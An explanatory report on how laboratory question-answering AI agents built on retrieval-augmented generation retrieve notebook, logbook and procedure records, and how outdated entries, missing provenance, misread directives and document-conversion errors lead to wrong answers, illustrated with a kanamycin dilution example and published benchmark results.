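# Reliability of AI agents that answer laboratory questions from retrieved documents

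## How a laboratory question-answering agent works and fails

A laboratory question-answering agent is software that searches an institution's own records and uses a language model to write an answer from what it finds. Staff type a question in ordinary words and get back a few sentences, usually with links to the source records. "Agent" means that the language model works in steps and can call other software, such as a search engine, a calculator or an instrument's data service. The underlying method, retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), finds passages in a document collection and gives them to the model to answer from.

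Several institutions already run such systems. The Advanced Light Source, an X-ray facility at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, has an "Accelerator Assistant" in its control room. According to *Osprey* (2025), it retrieves years of operating data and interacts with the live machine. *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (2026) reports that several accelerators had deployed the same software framework by 2026. Argonne National Laboratory has the APS-RAG system, described in *A corrective agentic hybrid RAG and an operations-grounded evaluation* (Sainju, Jarosz and colleagues, 2026). The drug company Bayer has PRINCE, which *From data silos to insights* (Vieira-Vieira, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2025) presents as a way to access decades of safety study reports.

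An answer can be wrong because the record is out of date or because a number changed when the record was added to the search index. The search may also miss the right page, or the model may fail to use the right page after the search finds it. Most published tests used weaker models than those now available, so newer models may score higher.

### What the records hold

An electronic laboratory notebook (ELN) is software in which researchers record experiments. NIH's *Guidelines and Policies for the Conduct of Research* (2025), the rules for the US National Institutes of Health's own scientists, require electronic records. Under these rules, a good record explains who did the work, what they did, when, why, how, and with which materials. Readers should be able to identify later corrections, and another group should be able to reconstruct the research from the records alone. Besides notebook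 pages, research records include protocols, calibration rules, and reagent details down to the lot number.

*Value-level data provenance in an electronic laboratory notebook* (Penkov and Shen, 2026) describes a notebook for a materials laboratory in which each item has a title, a free-text description, files, numerical values, protocols and links to other items. Human staff and language-model agents both read and write these records, the agents through structured tool calls. A concentration might therefore be in a numerical field with a unit, in free text, or in an attached file, and an agent that looks in only one of those places can miss it.

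Large facilities also keep electronic logbooks to track a machine from shift to shift. Sulc, Hellert and colleagues surveyed four US accelerator laboratories in *eLog analysis for accelerators* (2025). Fermilab's staff have used their logbook since 2013 for failures, repairs, tuning, beam studies, work planning and safety approvals. People write these entries in a hurry for colleagues who already know the context, so the entries are short and full of abbreviations. At SLAC, in California, physicists typically post screenshots without annotation.

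A standard operating procedure (SOP) is more formal. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA, 2001) defines it as written instructions for a routine or repetitive activity. A technical SOP lists the equipment and reagents, warns of hazards, and gives the steps in order, including calibration. It should carry a revision number and a date, and the organization should archive old versions so that people don't use them. Manuals and specifications describe how a piece of equipment works and its operating limits.

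The answer to a single question may be spread across several sources. In Sainju and colleagues' example of a lost beam, an operator records the event in the logbook, a maintenance request from days earlier describes the fault behind it, a colleague's wiki page explains the fix, a document store holds the specification, and the relevant setting is in live data. Each source has its own search tool, and a technician diagnosing a fault at 3 a.m. mostly wants to know what fixed it last time. Keyword search helps only if the technician guesses the words a colleague used. A language model with no access to the records is worse, since it can produce a fluent answer about a machine it has no information on.

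### One question, from record to answer

In a hypothetical example, a researcher is preparing 250 mL of growth medium that should contain the antibiotic kanamycin at 50 µg/mL, and asks the laboratory's agent how much stock solution to add. An old notebook entry lists the stock concentration as 10 mg/mL. A colleague later made a new batch and recorded its concentration as 50 mg/mL in a new entry.

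The arithmetic is the usual dilution rule, C₁V₁ = C₂V₂: concentration times volume is the same before and after dilution. With both concentrations in µg/mL,

- old stock: V₁ = (50 × 250) / 10,000 = 1.25 mL
- new stock: V₁ = (50 × 250) / 50,000 = 0.25 mL

So the right answer is now 0.25 mL. A researcher who follows the old entry but uses the new bottle adds 1.25 mL × 50 mg/mL = 62.5 mg of kanamycin, which brings the medium to about 250 µg/mL, five times the target.

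Most of the agent's software runs before anyone asks a question. It first converts the records to plain text, which is easy for a typed entry and much harder for a scanned page, a table or a photograph of a label. It then splits the text into passages, the units that the system indexes, retrieves and shows to the model. LmRaC, a tool that Craig and Drăghici (2024) built for questioning a user's own experiments, splits its literature sources at paragraphs. Splitting can remove context. If the colleague's note reads only "new batch, 50 mg/mL" and the word kanamycin is in the page title, the passage no longer shows which stock it concerns. Fermilab had a related problem because several of its accelerators have subsystems with the same names. Its staff solved it by adding a sentence such as "This is related to Booster" to the start of each entry before indexing.

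Many systems then build two indexes. A keyword index ranks passages by the words they share with the question, which works well for exact names and part numbers. A vector index uses a small model to turn each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers (768 at Fermilab) that is similar for texts of similar meaning. The system turns the question into a list of the same length and looks for the nearest passages. It can therefore match a question about "kanamycin" to an entry about "Kan aliquots" if the embedding model places the two close together.

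The agent usually rewrites the question before searching. It expands abbreviations, adds synonyms and may produce several versions to search with. *Building Reliable Agentic AI Systems* (Kulkarni, 2026) shows PRINCE turning a question about symptoms in one study into keywords, a filter on the study number and five paraphrases. The kanamycin question might become "kanamycin stock concentration" and "Kan stock mg/mL", among others.

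The system has to merge the ranked lists that the search returns. Keyword and vector scores are on different scales, so the Advanced Light Source merges by rank. In the common form of this method, each list adds 1/(60 + rank) to a passage's total, so a passage that ranks high in both lists rises to the top. A reranker, which is a model that reads the question together with each candidate passage, then reorders the candidates. It is slower but more accurate than the first search, and at the Advanced Light Source it also discards entries below a score threshold. None of these steps favors recent records. Fermilab's staff noticed that a logbook entry could match a query closely and still matter little because it was six years old, so they drop the weak matches and sort the rest by date, which could determine the answer in the kanamycin example.

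The model then reads the remaining passages. LmRaC, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, had the model score each paragraph's usefulness out of ten and kept those that scored seven or more. If the passages seem insufficient, an agent can search again. It can also call a tool, which here might be a calculator for the dilution or a query to the freezer inventory. Finally, the model writes the answer and attaches citations. Sulc and colleagues give an example from the Advanced Light Source, where somebody asked the logbook agent what "BPM 5,11" was. The agent identified it as a beam position monitor in the storage ring and described its failure in April 2024, citing logbook entry numbers that a reader could look up. A good reply to the kanamycin question would give 0.25 mL, link to the later entry, and mention that an older entry has a different strength.

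A proposal for ELBE, an electron accelerator in Dresden, shows how a facility adapts this sequence to machine data. Mirian (2026), in *Integration of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge Access*, plans to combine logbooks, manuals, reports from the interlocks (the circuits that stop the machine when something is unsafe) and archived measurements. The system would:

1. normalize the operator's question, sorting out acronyms, component names and hints about time;
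2. compute its embedding;
3. retrieve the closest passages;
4. filter them by subsystem and time;
5. if the question concerns a particular event, fetch the archived measurements from around that moment and reduce them to averages, extremes and trends;
6. put question, passages and summary into one prompt;
7. generate an answer with its sources.

Step 5 adds useful context, since a logbook entry about a beam trip is more informative alongside the state of the magnets at the time. This step requires synchronized clocks, and Mirian lists imperfect time synchronization among the current problems, along with inconsistent names across subsystems and uneven logbook quality. The order of steps 3 and 4 is worth rechecking before anyone builds the system. If the filter runs only after the system has picked its few closest passages, and those all come from the wrong subsystem, the system will have nothing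 to answer from. ELBE's system would support operators' decisions and take no control actions. It is still a plan, so nobody knows yet how often its answers would be right.

### Three kinds of failure

A grounding failure is an answer that is not based on the right evidence, because the agent failed to find, read or follow it. The kanamycin agent might retrieve only the old entry, retrieve both entries but calculate from the wrong one, or find neither and use a stock strength that is common in its training data. That last answer contains an unsupported claim, often called a hallucination, which is a statement that the retrieved evidence does not support.

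Garbled output is text, numbers, units or tool messages that were corrupted during conversion, transfer or generation. An obvious example is a scanner reading "µ" as "m", which multiplies a quantity by a thousand. Dropping a zero from a stock concentration is a smaller change on the page but a more dangerous error.

An answer is unverified if someone acts on it before any person or program has checked it against its source, so even a correct answer can be unverified. A wrong volume on a screen does no harm until someone pipettes it, but in some systems the agent can act without a person. *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* notes that the Osprey framework lets an agent write control logic and machine settings directly, and at the Advanced Light Source, operating limits protect the machine by blocking unauthorized changes.

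Here is what several of these errors would do to the kanamycin answer, with the 50 mg/mL bottle on the bench:

| What happened | Volume in the answer | Kanamycin in the medium |
|---|---|---|
| The agent used the later entry | 0.25 mL | 50 µg/mL |
| The agent used the old 10 mg/mL entry | 1.25 mL | about 250 µg/mL |
| The agent found no entry and assumed 25 mg/mL | 0.5 mL | about 100 µg/mL |
| Conversion dropped a zero, so 50 mg/mL became 5 mg/mL | 2.5 mL | about 500 µg/mL |
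| The model wrote µL where it should have written mL | 0.25 µL | about 0.05 µg/mL |
| The target became 50 mg/mL instead of 50 µg/mL | 250 mL | undiluted stock |

Thousandfold errors are easy to notice. Nobody would add 250 mL of stock to make 250 mL of medium, and 0.25 µL is suspiciously little for a flask that size. Errors of two- to tenfold are harder to notice because real stocks differ by that much. BioNumbers' *Working concentration (dilution) of kanamycin used for selection* lists a 10 mg/mL stock. Two Cold Spring Harbor recipes, *Kanamycin (Kan; 25 mg/mL)* (2024) and *Kanamycin Stock Solution (1000×)* (2023), use 25 mg/mL and 50 mg/mL. So 1.25 mL, 0.5 mL and 0.25 mL can each be correct, depending on the laboratory's stock.

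The 1.25 mL answer is probably the worst of these, because its citation is real and its arithmetic is correct. This laboratory also used that volume until the new batch, so a senior colleague asked for a second opinion may well confirm it from memory.

### Faithful answers and correct answers

An answer is faithful if it agrees with the evidence the agent retrieved. It is correct if it agrees with the facts, here those about the bottle in the freezer. Faithful answers are usually correct, but an answer can be faithful but wrong, or correct but unfaithful.

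Suppose the agent retrieves only the old 10 mg/mL entry. The model ignores it, calculates from the common 50 mg/mL recipe instead, and answers 0.25 mL, citing the old entry. The volume is correct, but a researcher who follows the link will find a concentration that gives 1.25 mL. *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?* (2026) treats this as a general problem with cited answers, which can be correct even when their sources don't support them.

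An agent can also produce an answer from memory and then look for a document that agrees with it. If it gets 0.25 mL this way and attaches the later notebook entry afterward, nobody reading the reply can tell. The problem appears when the laboratory next changes its stock, say to 25 mg/mL, and the agent still answers 0.25 mL. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, point out that researchers use "faithfulness" in two senses. In the first, the cited document supports the statement. In the second, which they call citation faithfulness, the document must also have caused the model to make the statement. "Faithfulness" on its own normally has the first sense, because a reader can check for support by comparing the answer with the source.

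The 1.25 mL answer is the opposite case, faithful to the old entry but wrong about the bottle. Craig and Drăghici deliberately produced answers like this by putting false information into LmRaC's experiment documents, to confirm that the model answered from the documents and not from its own knowledge. Restricting answers to cited paragraphs doesn't protect against a bad record, and they warn users that misinformation in the experiment documents can lead to factually incorrect answers. They also say that the restriction virtually eliminates any chance of hallucination, which may hold for invention by the model.

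Retrieved documents can contain errors that nobody planted. Herman Lab's *How to make LB liquid plus antibiotics*, a page of instructions from a university laboratory, gives the final concentration of the antibiotic chloramphenicol in liquid medium as 25 mg/ml in the text and 25 µg/ml in the table below it. The text has the wrong unit, because the page prescribes 100 µL of a 25 mg/mL stock in 100 mL of medium, which makes 25 µg/mL. The page also gives the kanamycin concentration for growing cosmids (a type of DNA carrier) as 20 µg/ml in the text and 100 µg/ml in the table. Calculation helps less here, because the volume in the text does produce 20 µg/mL, which shows only that the text is internally consistent. An agent could cite either line faithfully, and somebody would have to ask the people who work in the laboratory which concentration they intend.

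Checking an answer against its cited source therefore doesn't reliably show whether the answer is correct. Of the two kanamycin answers that cite the old entry, the check passes 1.25 mL, which is wrong, and rejects 0.25 mL, which is right.

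## What laboratory records omit or leave out of date

The old kanamycin entry was accurate when it was written and became misleading only when the laboratory changed its stock. Records can also mislead an agent because a result is missing, a number has lost its link to the sample and file behind it, or a researcher's passing doubt reads like an instruction. Even a more capable model will notice such a defect only if something else in the records reveals it.

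### Missing results and missing context

Many results never reach a searchable record. *Data‐Driven Materials Science for Energy‐Sustainable Applications* notes that PhD students and postdoctoral researchers have often taken their handwritten notebooks with them when they left their universities. Their theses remain in libraries but mostly contain positive results. An agent that searches the remaining records for failed attempts at a synthesis may find none and tell a researcher that nobody has tried it.

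Results can also go missing in an electronic notebook. Penkov and Shen audited the records of their own materials laboratory from March to October 2026. Seven people and several language-model clients wrote to the notebook 7,710 times, and the models made 26% of those writes. The 24 projects in the audit held 2,676 files but only 674 numerical values. Penkov and Shen then traced eight studies, six recorded by people and two by agents, from the sample to the stored numbers.

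In one of the agent-recorded studies, an autonomous agent that deposits thin coatings stored 14 input settings but no results in numerical fields. In the other, a program that wrote up the agent's session logs created 79 items and attached 397 files but stored nothing in numerical fields. Both programs put the results in free-text descriptions, along with the name of the source file and the identifier of the accepted analysis. The numbers that Penkov and Shen spot-checked matched the files. But a question-answering agent that queries only the numerical fields could report that the notebook has no layer thickness for the sample, and its answer would accurately reflect what it retrieved.

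Accelerator logbooks usually record the event but omit its context. For example, a post might read "RF tripped again, reset, ok" above a screenshot. The next shift would understand it, but someone reading it six months later would need to know which machine's radio-frequency system tripped, what "again" refers to and what the screenshot shows. Sulc and colleagues report that other researchers at SLAC struggle to understand the physicists' screenshots, that operators' posts lack tags, and that it is often hard to work out afterward what happened during a shift. At Jefferson Lab, graduate students and specialists describe the same event differently, and critical details are often missing. Fermilab adds the machine's name to each entry based on tags that staff choose by hand, so this method can't help with untagged entries.

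A text index also misses whatever appears only in an image. *Towards Unlocking Insights from Logbooks Using AI* (Sulc, Hartmann and colleagues, 2024) describes a partial fix at DESY, a German accelerator center, where the logbook saves control system readings whenever someone takes a screenshot. At the time, CERN left logbooks out of its AccGPT assistant because of concerns about their quality.

### Superseded values

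An outdated document can mislead a model that would otherwise answer correctly. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) tested models on 317 cases in medicine, law, software and platform policy where official guidance had changed. Models answered with and without one outdated document, and the study counted how often the document turned a correct answer into a wrong one. This happened to 30% of answers from Llama models and 37% from Qwen models. Adding an instruction to follow the document raised the figures to 66% and 75%. Such instructions are common in RAG systems because they discourage models from making things up. GPT-5.5, a much stronger model, abandoned 74 of 83 medical answers that it had got right without the document.

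A laboratory's agent is in a worse position than these models because no training data contains the strength of the stock in a particular freezer, so the agent can rely only on the records.

In a second experiment, Ahmed and colleagues kept the old document unchanged and varied the date of the question, so that the document was valid on one date and obsolete on the other. With dates alone, the models changed their answers only modestly. When the prompt also stated when the old guidance stopped applying, Qwen2.5-72B switched correctly in all 50 cases. Llama-3.1-70B switched correctly in 47 cases when this information was in a sentence and in all 50 when it was in a small table. Smaller models improved less. Adding "not valid after 3 March" to the old kanamycin entry would therefore help, but people rarely go back and do that.

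The obvious alternative is to let the latest entry win. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Bookkeeping, Composition, or Unreachable Gold?*, wrote this rule as an ordinary program with no language model in it. They ran it on a part of the MemoryAgentBench test that gives numbered lists of facts, some of which contradict earlier ones. The program works as follows:

1. It turns each sentence into a subject, a relation and an object, so "The capital of India is New Delhi" becomes (India, capital, New Delhi).
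2. It groups statements that share a subject and a relation.
3. It keeps only the statement with the highest number in each group.
4. It looks up the answer, chaining several lookups if the question requires them.

The current value for subject *s* and relation *r* is *o*ⱼ, the object of the highest-numbered statement *j* about (*s*, *r*). For (kanamycin stock, concentration), the program would find 10 mg/mL, then 50 mg/mL, and return 50 mg/mL.

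The program answered 80.25% of 800 questions correctly. Gemini 2.5 Pro, reading the full lists, answered 75.0% correctly and missed 98 of the 642 questions that the program got right. Leaving the bookkeeping to ordinary code seems sensible when records are this regular. Laboratory notes are much less regular, so something still has to recognize that "Kan aliquots" and "new batch" refer to the same stock before the rule can compare them.

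The rule also applies whether the later statement is a correction or a mistake. In one of the lists, statement 158 gives New Delhi as the capital of India and statement 341 gives Grosseto, a town in Italy. The program therefore answers Grosseto, but the test's answer key has New Delhi. In 67 of the program's 158 errors, the expected answer depended on a statement that a later one had overwritten. Pakhomov and Nijkamp classify these as ambiguous questions and don't claim that the answer key is wrong. In a laboratory notebook, the same rule would replace an older, correct value with a new typing error.

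Sometimes the latest entry is true and still gives the wrong answer. Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?*, built a test called StateMemBench out of such cases, set in long conversations about research, shopping and personal finance. Laboratory versions are easy to imagine:

- **A temporary exception.** Someone writes "run the incubator at 35 °C this week". Nobody writes anything when the week ends, so 35 °C is still the latest entry.
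- **A calculated value.** Someone updates the kanamycin stock to 50 mg/mL, but the protocol page still gives 1.25 mL, which was the volume for the old stock.
- **A change with a narrow scope.** One project tries a lower antibiotic concentration for a fragile strain. An agent that treats this as the new standard gives everyone else the wrong dose.

Their own system, StateMem, marks a replaced value as superseded but keeps it for later inspection. It also stores the dependencies between values and flags dependent values for rechecking when an input changes. In the kanamycin case, it would flag the 1.25 mL. Using DeepSeek-V4-Flash, StateMem scored 36.3% on the test, compared with 20.5% for the best alternative. It still got nearly two-thirds of the questions wrong, even though the conversations stated every dependency outright, which laboratory records seldom do.

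### Unrecorded links between sample, file and analysis

Provenance is the recorded chain from a value back to the sample, instrument, file and person that produced it. Penkov and Shen's notebook preserves the early part of this chain well. It arranges records as a tree, with a process such as a coating run at the root, the samples from that process below it, and the measurements on each sample below that. Anyone who opens a measurement file can see which sample it belongs to.

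The link from the file to the stored number was missing. In the original design, a stored value had a quantity, a unit and a parent item, but no field for its source file. The six studies recorded by people contained 26 stored values. Penkov and Shen compared each with what the notebook's own file-reading software extracted from the attached files:

| Studies | Stored values | Matched a file | Differed from the file | No matching quantity in any file |
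|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coatings, etching and friction | 12 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| X-ray optics | 14 | 11 | 0 | 3 |

Staff had typed even the matching values by hand. For one coating, the notebook listed a hardness of 14.1 GPa, but rereading the attached file gave 8.97 GPa. Somebody might have changed the file, a new version of the reading software might calculate hardness differently, or the person who typed 14.1 might have averaged a different set of measurements. Nothing in the database showed which had happened. Another coating had two different pairs of hardness and stiffness values, and neither pair was marked as current.

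The clearest example of a record that could mislead an agent comes from a study of a coating made of alternating ruthenium and carbon layers. The laboratory measured how strongly the coating reflected X-rays at different angles, then used software to find the layer thicknesses that best fit the measurements. Researchers often repeat such a fit with different assumptions before they accept one. The notebook item for this analysis held two fit files, one with another sample's code in its title, and no field recorded which fit the laboratory had accepted. An agent asked for the layer thickness could open the wrong file, copy its value correctly and cite it. The citation would lead to a real fit file stored under the right measurement of the right sample.

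This problem probably affects many laboratories. Penkov and Shen checked the documentation and source code of five other platforms (eLabFTW, openBIS, RSpace, NOMAD and Chemotion) and found none that links an individual number to both its source file and the version of the software that extracted it. *Ten simple rules for managing laboratory information* recommends a similar link between each version of a protocol and the data it produced, because minor variations can significantly change an experiment's outcome.

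### Tentative remarks that read like instructions

People write notebook entries before they know how the experiment will turn out, so the entries mix observations, doubts and ideas. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Notes2Skills*, study what happens when an agent treats these all alike. The agent may discard data because the notebook's author wasn't sure a reading was reliable, an error the paper calls uncertainty laundering. It may also keep data that the author firmly said to cut, because it mistakes the instruction for another opinion, which the paper calls directive loss.

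Their system works in two stages. First, a language model reads each piece of a notebook and decides whether it contains a directive, meaning anything that should affect how someone processes the data later. If it does, the model assigns it a type, such as a data-quality warning or a changed procedure, and one of three labels for the author's certainty:

- FACT, for a statement without hedging;
- JUDGMENT, for a tentative or qualitative assessment;
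- SUGGESTION, for optional advice.

The label FACT means only that the author sounded sure, and the author may still be wrong. In the second stage, an ordinary program copies each directive, its label and the original excerpt into a file that an agent can load.

Liu and colleagues ran the second stage on 149 directives from informal notebooks, open online notebooks and published protocols, and it preserved the labels and sources of all 149. This is useful but expected of a program that copies, and it doesn't show that the first stage finds the right directives. The best model in the first stage, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with worked examples, correctly identified all three of a directive's presence, type and certainty in only 52% of test segments.

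They then tested the complete system on 48 files from three nanopore sessions. A nanopore is a tiny hole, and the instrument records how the electric current through it changes as molecules pass. For each file, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to choose whether to keep the whole recording, flag it for review, raise the detection threshold, cut the recording at a certain time or skip it. A separate program blocked the last three actions unless both a directive and the signal supported them. When it blocked an action, it usually sent the file to review instead. Experts had decided the right action for each file beforehand.

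The labels alone did not make the agent careful. In one session of 22 files, an agent that could see the directives, labels and excerpts but lacked the full system's checks chose correctly for only 2, while the full system got all 22 right. The simpler agent's prompt also told it to take the most severe action when several directives applied, which probably contributed to its errors. In the session where the notes were mostly firm, the simpler agent did slightly better, getting 8 of 9 files right against the full system's 7.

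Those results for the full system used directives and labels that people had checked. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 supplied them instead, performance fell sharply in two of the sessions:

| Session | Files | Correct with human-checked directives | Correct with model-predicted directives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saturation-A (mostly uncertain notes) | 17 | 15 | 14 |
| Saturation-B | 22 | 22 | 15 |
| Step-drop (mostly firm notes) | 9 | 7 | 2 |

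The model missed few real directives, but it extracted many that the author hadn't given. Only 35% of the directives it extracted in Saturation-B were real, and 48% in Step-drop. The second stage then kept the false ones. Three sessions are too few to estimate an error rate for other laboratories, but on this evidence a person should check the extracted directives before an agent acts on them.

Summaries can also remove an author's caution. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025) reports that ChatGPT-4o's summaries of abstracts were 9 times more likely than the abstracts to contain generalized conclusions. LLaMA 3.3 70B's summaries were 39 times more likely to contain them, while Claude models had the lowest rates. If a laboratory has a model summarize its notes before indexing them, the index could therefore omit doubts recorded in the notes.

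### Version links, sources and changed files

The most direct remedy for superseded values is to record which document replaced which, and when. *VersionRAG* (Huwiler, Stockinger and Fürst, 2025) builds these links into the index. The system groups the versions of each document, puts them in order and links every passage to its version. It also stores the changes between versions, which it takes from a change log or finds by comparing the texts. If a question names a version, the system searches only that version's passages. On 100 questions about software documentation, using DeepSeek-R1 70B, it answered 90% correctly, compared with 58% for ordinary retrieval. On questions about a specific version, the scores were 100% and 55%. However, notebook entries usually lack the version numbers that software manuals have.

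For procedures and manuals, a simpler option is to let agents search only documents in a published state, as *ContextNest* (2026) does. An index that also covers the version history may return old versions alongside current ones. The restriction works if somebody reliably withdraws the old procedure.

Version links can do harm when they are incomplete. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, tested judge models, which are language models that check another model's answers. The judges had to spot answers that cited an internet standard after a newer one had replaced it. They saw the titles, dates and abstracts of both standards, and in some runs also a line from a replacement record with half its links deleted. These are the results for the 24 outdated citations whose link was missing:

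| Judge model | Caught from the texts alone | Caught with the incomplete record |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 |

The record listed these standards as "in force", and the judges mostly accepted this. Changing the wording to "no replacement recorded", which was true, didn't help. When warned that the record was incomplete, every model except Gemma caught most of the cases the record had made it miss, but false alarms also returned. A laboratory that adds version links to only some of its records should probably include such a warning wherever an agent reads them.

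For numbers that have lost their source, Penkov and Shen redesigned their notebook so that every value carries a source label:

- "Reader" values come from a file, and the notebook stores the file, the reading software, its version and the name of the extracted quantity.
- "Derived" values come from a formula that the server calculates, and the notebook stores the formula and its inputs.
- "Manual" values are ones that a person typed.
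- "Unknown" covers everything else.

The notebook also saves choices that affect the result. In one test, the measured height of a coating ranged from 230 to 770 nm depending on which areas of the surface map a user selected, so the notebook saves the coordinates of those areas. An automatic check can then repeat each extraction and flag any value that no longer matches. In two new studies, agents stored 46 values this way, and all passed the check. A separate script working from the raw files reproduced 44 of them closely and the other two to within about 10%.

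Penkov and Shen's conclusion that the new design closed every gap they had found seems too strong. A reader can now see which fit file a thickness came from, but the notebook still has no field for the fit that the laboratory accepted, which they list as future work. The notebook also overwrites old numbers when someone edits them, whereas *Laboratory quality management system fundamentals* calls for corrections that show who made them, when and why, without obscuring the original. Both test studies were short, and Penkov owns the company that develops the software.

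Linking records takes effort, so automating it helps. *Towards Defect Phase Diagrams* (2025) describes a companion app for the openBIS notebook. The researcher links an entry to its sample and instrument, and the app fills in the instrument details and extracts further information from the uploaded files.

Files can also change after somebody cites them. A researcher might fix a bug and regenerate a figure while the notebook still describes the old one. *K-Dense BYOK* (Brueckner, Patel and colleagues, 2026) presents a research assistant that detects such changes. Whenever its agent reads or writes a file, the application logs a fingerprint, a short code computed from the file's contents that changes if even one character does. The agent has no tool for editing this log. The application shows each cited file as current, stale or unverified, and flags any citation older than the file's latest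 version. Notebook entries are also permanent. A correction is a new entry linked to and from the original, which stays visible but struck through.

The application detects changes by file size and modification time, so it can miss an edit that alters neither, and it doesn't yet log work done on remote computers. Brueckner and colleagues, who all work for the company that develops it, compared it with two other platforms by scoring the files each one delivered. They did not measure how often the log detects an outdated citation. Fingerprints also cover only files, so if a colleague puts a new bottle of kanamycin with a different concentration in the freezer without recording it, the application still treats a cited file that gives the old concentration as current.

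## How text, numbers and units become garbled

A complete, current record can still reach the agent with the wrong number in it. Software can change the text when it converts a document, when one program passes a message to another, or when the model writes its answer. Simple automatic tests catch many of these changes, but every test misses some.

### From page to text

A PDF exported from a word processor consists mostly of instructions for drawing characters at particular positions. The file often doesn't record which characters belong to the same column, or that a small raised 5 is an exponent. Software that converts the PDF to text has to work this out from the characters' positions and sizes. If it only joins neighboring characters, "10⁵ cells" becomes "105 cells".

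A scan contains only an image, so extracting its text requires optical character recognition (OCR). Some OCR systems divide the page into blocks and read each one with a separate tool for text, tables or formulas. They lose text if they miss a block. Others use a vision-language model, a language model that also accepts images, to transcribe the whole page. The model can add a fluent sentence that isn't on the page.

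Typed entries need no OCR, but their characters can still change. UTF-8, the usual standard for text, stores "µ" as two bytes, C2 and B5. A program that decodes them as Latin-1, an older standard, reads each byte as a separate character, "Â" and "µ", so 50 µg/mL becomes 50 Âµg/mL. Similarly, 37 °C becomes 37 Â°C. This error is fairly harmless, because a reader can guess what happened and a program can reverse it.

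If a cleaning step deletes every character outside the basic English set, 50 µg/mL becomes 50 g/mL, a millionfold change that leaves no garbled character to reveal the error. A similar problem affects older documents that use the Symbol font, where "µ" has the same code as the letter "m". A converter that ignores the font turns µg into mg.

Doulcet, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ParseBench-2*, list 240 types of conversion error, which they inserted into correct pages to test methods of scoring converters. Here is what some of them could do to a laboratory record:

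| On the page | After conversion | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁵ | 105 | a count almost a thousand times too low |
| 20 mg/L | 20 g/L | a thousandfold error |
| must not freeze | must freeze | the opposite instruction |
| March 4 | April 3 | a plausible but wrong date |
| 35 | 3.5 | a speck on the scan has become a decimal point |
| < 0.5 | 0.5 | a detection limit now looks like a measurement |
| an empty cell in a table row | no cell | every later value in the row is under the wrong header |

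Sainju and colleagues index text that OCR extracts from screenshots of staff chat, so a misread setting can become searchable. Their system updates its index daily but fetches only new or changed records. A garbled passage could therefore stay in the index until somebody edits the record or rebuilds the index, even after the OCR software improves.

### Why an average hides a changed digit

The traditional way to score a converter is to count the insertions, deletions and substitutions that would turn its output into the correct text, then divide by the length of the text:

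similarity = 1 − (edits / length)

Suppose a 3,000-character page gives the kanamycin stock as 50 mg/mL and the converter drops the zero. This is one edit, so the similarity is 1 − 1/3,000, or 99.97%. Another converter that gets every number right but differs from the reference in 30 harmless spaces scores lower, at 99.0%.

Doulcet and colleagues, who work for the document-conversion company LlamaIndex, instead began by deciding how much each error should cost on a scale of 100 points:

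- A critical error can mislead a reader, such as a wrong amount, and must cost at least 10 points however long the page is.
- A major error leaves a visible gap, such as a missing value, and must cost at least 5.
- A minor error preserves the meaning, such as a typo, and may cost 1 to 25.
- A harmless variation, such as the same table in a different markup language, must cost nothing.

Coding agents then revised the scoring programs until they followed these rules more closely, and people reviewed each change. One early version gave too small a penalty when 35 became 3.5. After a revision, this error lowered the score by at least 10 points on 98% of test tables, up from 56%.

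For every part of the test except locating items on the page, the final page score is

S = min(parsing score, severity cap)

The parsing score measures how much of the content the converter recovered. The severity cap is 1 minus the total penalties for detected errors, with a minimum of zero. If a converter recovers 97% of a page but its error penalties total 0.4, the cap is 0.6 and the page scores 60 out of 100. In a real case, Mistral OCR 4.1 invented a table of percentages. Its output and a correct conversion of the same page both scored 98.6 on an older metric, but on ParseBench-2 the output with the invented table scored 58.7 and the correct one 100.

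The researchers set the severity levels by their own judgment, and the penalty ranges overlap, so a typo could carry a larger penalty than a wrong dose. They also tuned the scoring programs on the same kinds of inserted error they used to test them. A laboratory would probably want to change some of the levels. For example, ParseBench-2 counts units missing from a table as a major error, not a critical one, and leaves the change from "µg" to "ug" out of the grading as debatable. Users can change the penalties and recalculate the scores without converting the pages again.

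### What current converters get wrong

ParseBench-2 covers 4,317 pages from business and government documents. Doulcet and colleagues tested 44 configurations: 19 commercial document parsers, 16 directly prompted vision-language models, and 9 models with downloadable weights. The best in each group were LlamaParse (Agentic Plus) at 90.1, Claude Opus 5.5 at 85.7, and Infinity-Parser2 Pro at 77.1. Claude Opus 5.5 did better than LlamaParse on plain text. The test is LlamaIndex's own, and the company sells LlamaParse, so an independent test would be useful.

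| System | Overall score | Text | Tables | Critical errors per page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LlamaParse (Agentic Plus) | 90.1 | 90.3 | 94.6 | 0.63 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 85.7 | 92.7 | 94.1 | 0.75 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (low reasoning) | 84.2 | 89.7 | 92.8 | 1.26 |
| Mistral OCR 4.1 with annotation | 72.5 | 84.5 | 81.8 | 7.13 |
| Mistral OCR 4.1 | 67.8 | 85.1 | 81.8 | 2.02 |

The last column, critical errors per page, matters most to a laboratory. At 0.63 per page, a thousand similar pages would contain about 630 critical errors, though difficult pages probably account for a large share of them. The two Mistral rows show that a higher score can come with more critical errors. The annotation option raised the score for charts from 1.2 to 29.8 but more than tripled critical errors per page, presumably because the converter started writing down chart values and got many of them wrong. If a laboratory's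 agent will use chart values, a converter that leaves charts out may be safer.

Document-parsing models read scans and photographs less accurately than clean pages. *How Far Is Document Parsing from Solved?* (2026) presents PureDocBench, which has 1,475 artificial pages, each in three versions: a clean image, a digitally degraded one, and a photograph or compressed screenshot. Across 58 models, the average score was 3.3 points lower on the degraded images than on the clean ones, and 11.6 points lower on the photographs and screenshots. GLM-5.3-Flash had the highest average over all three versions, 79.7 out of 100. Human annotators couldn't reliably read the text in 83 of the photographs and screenshots.

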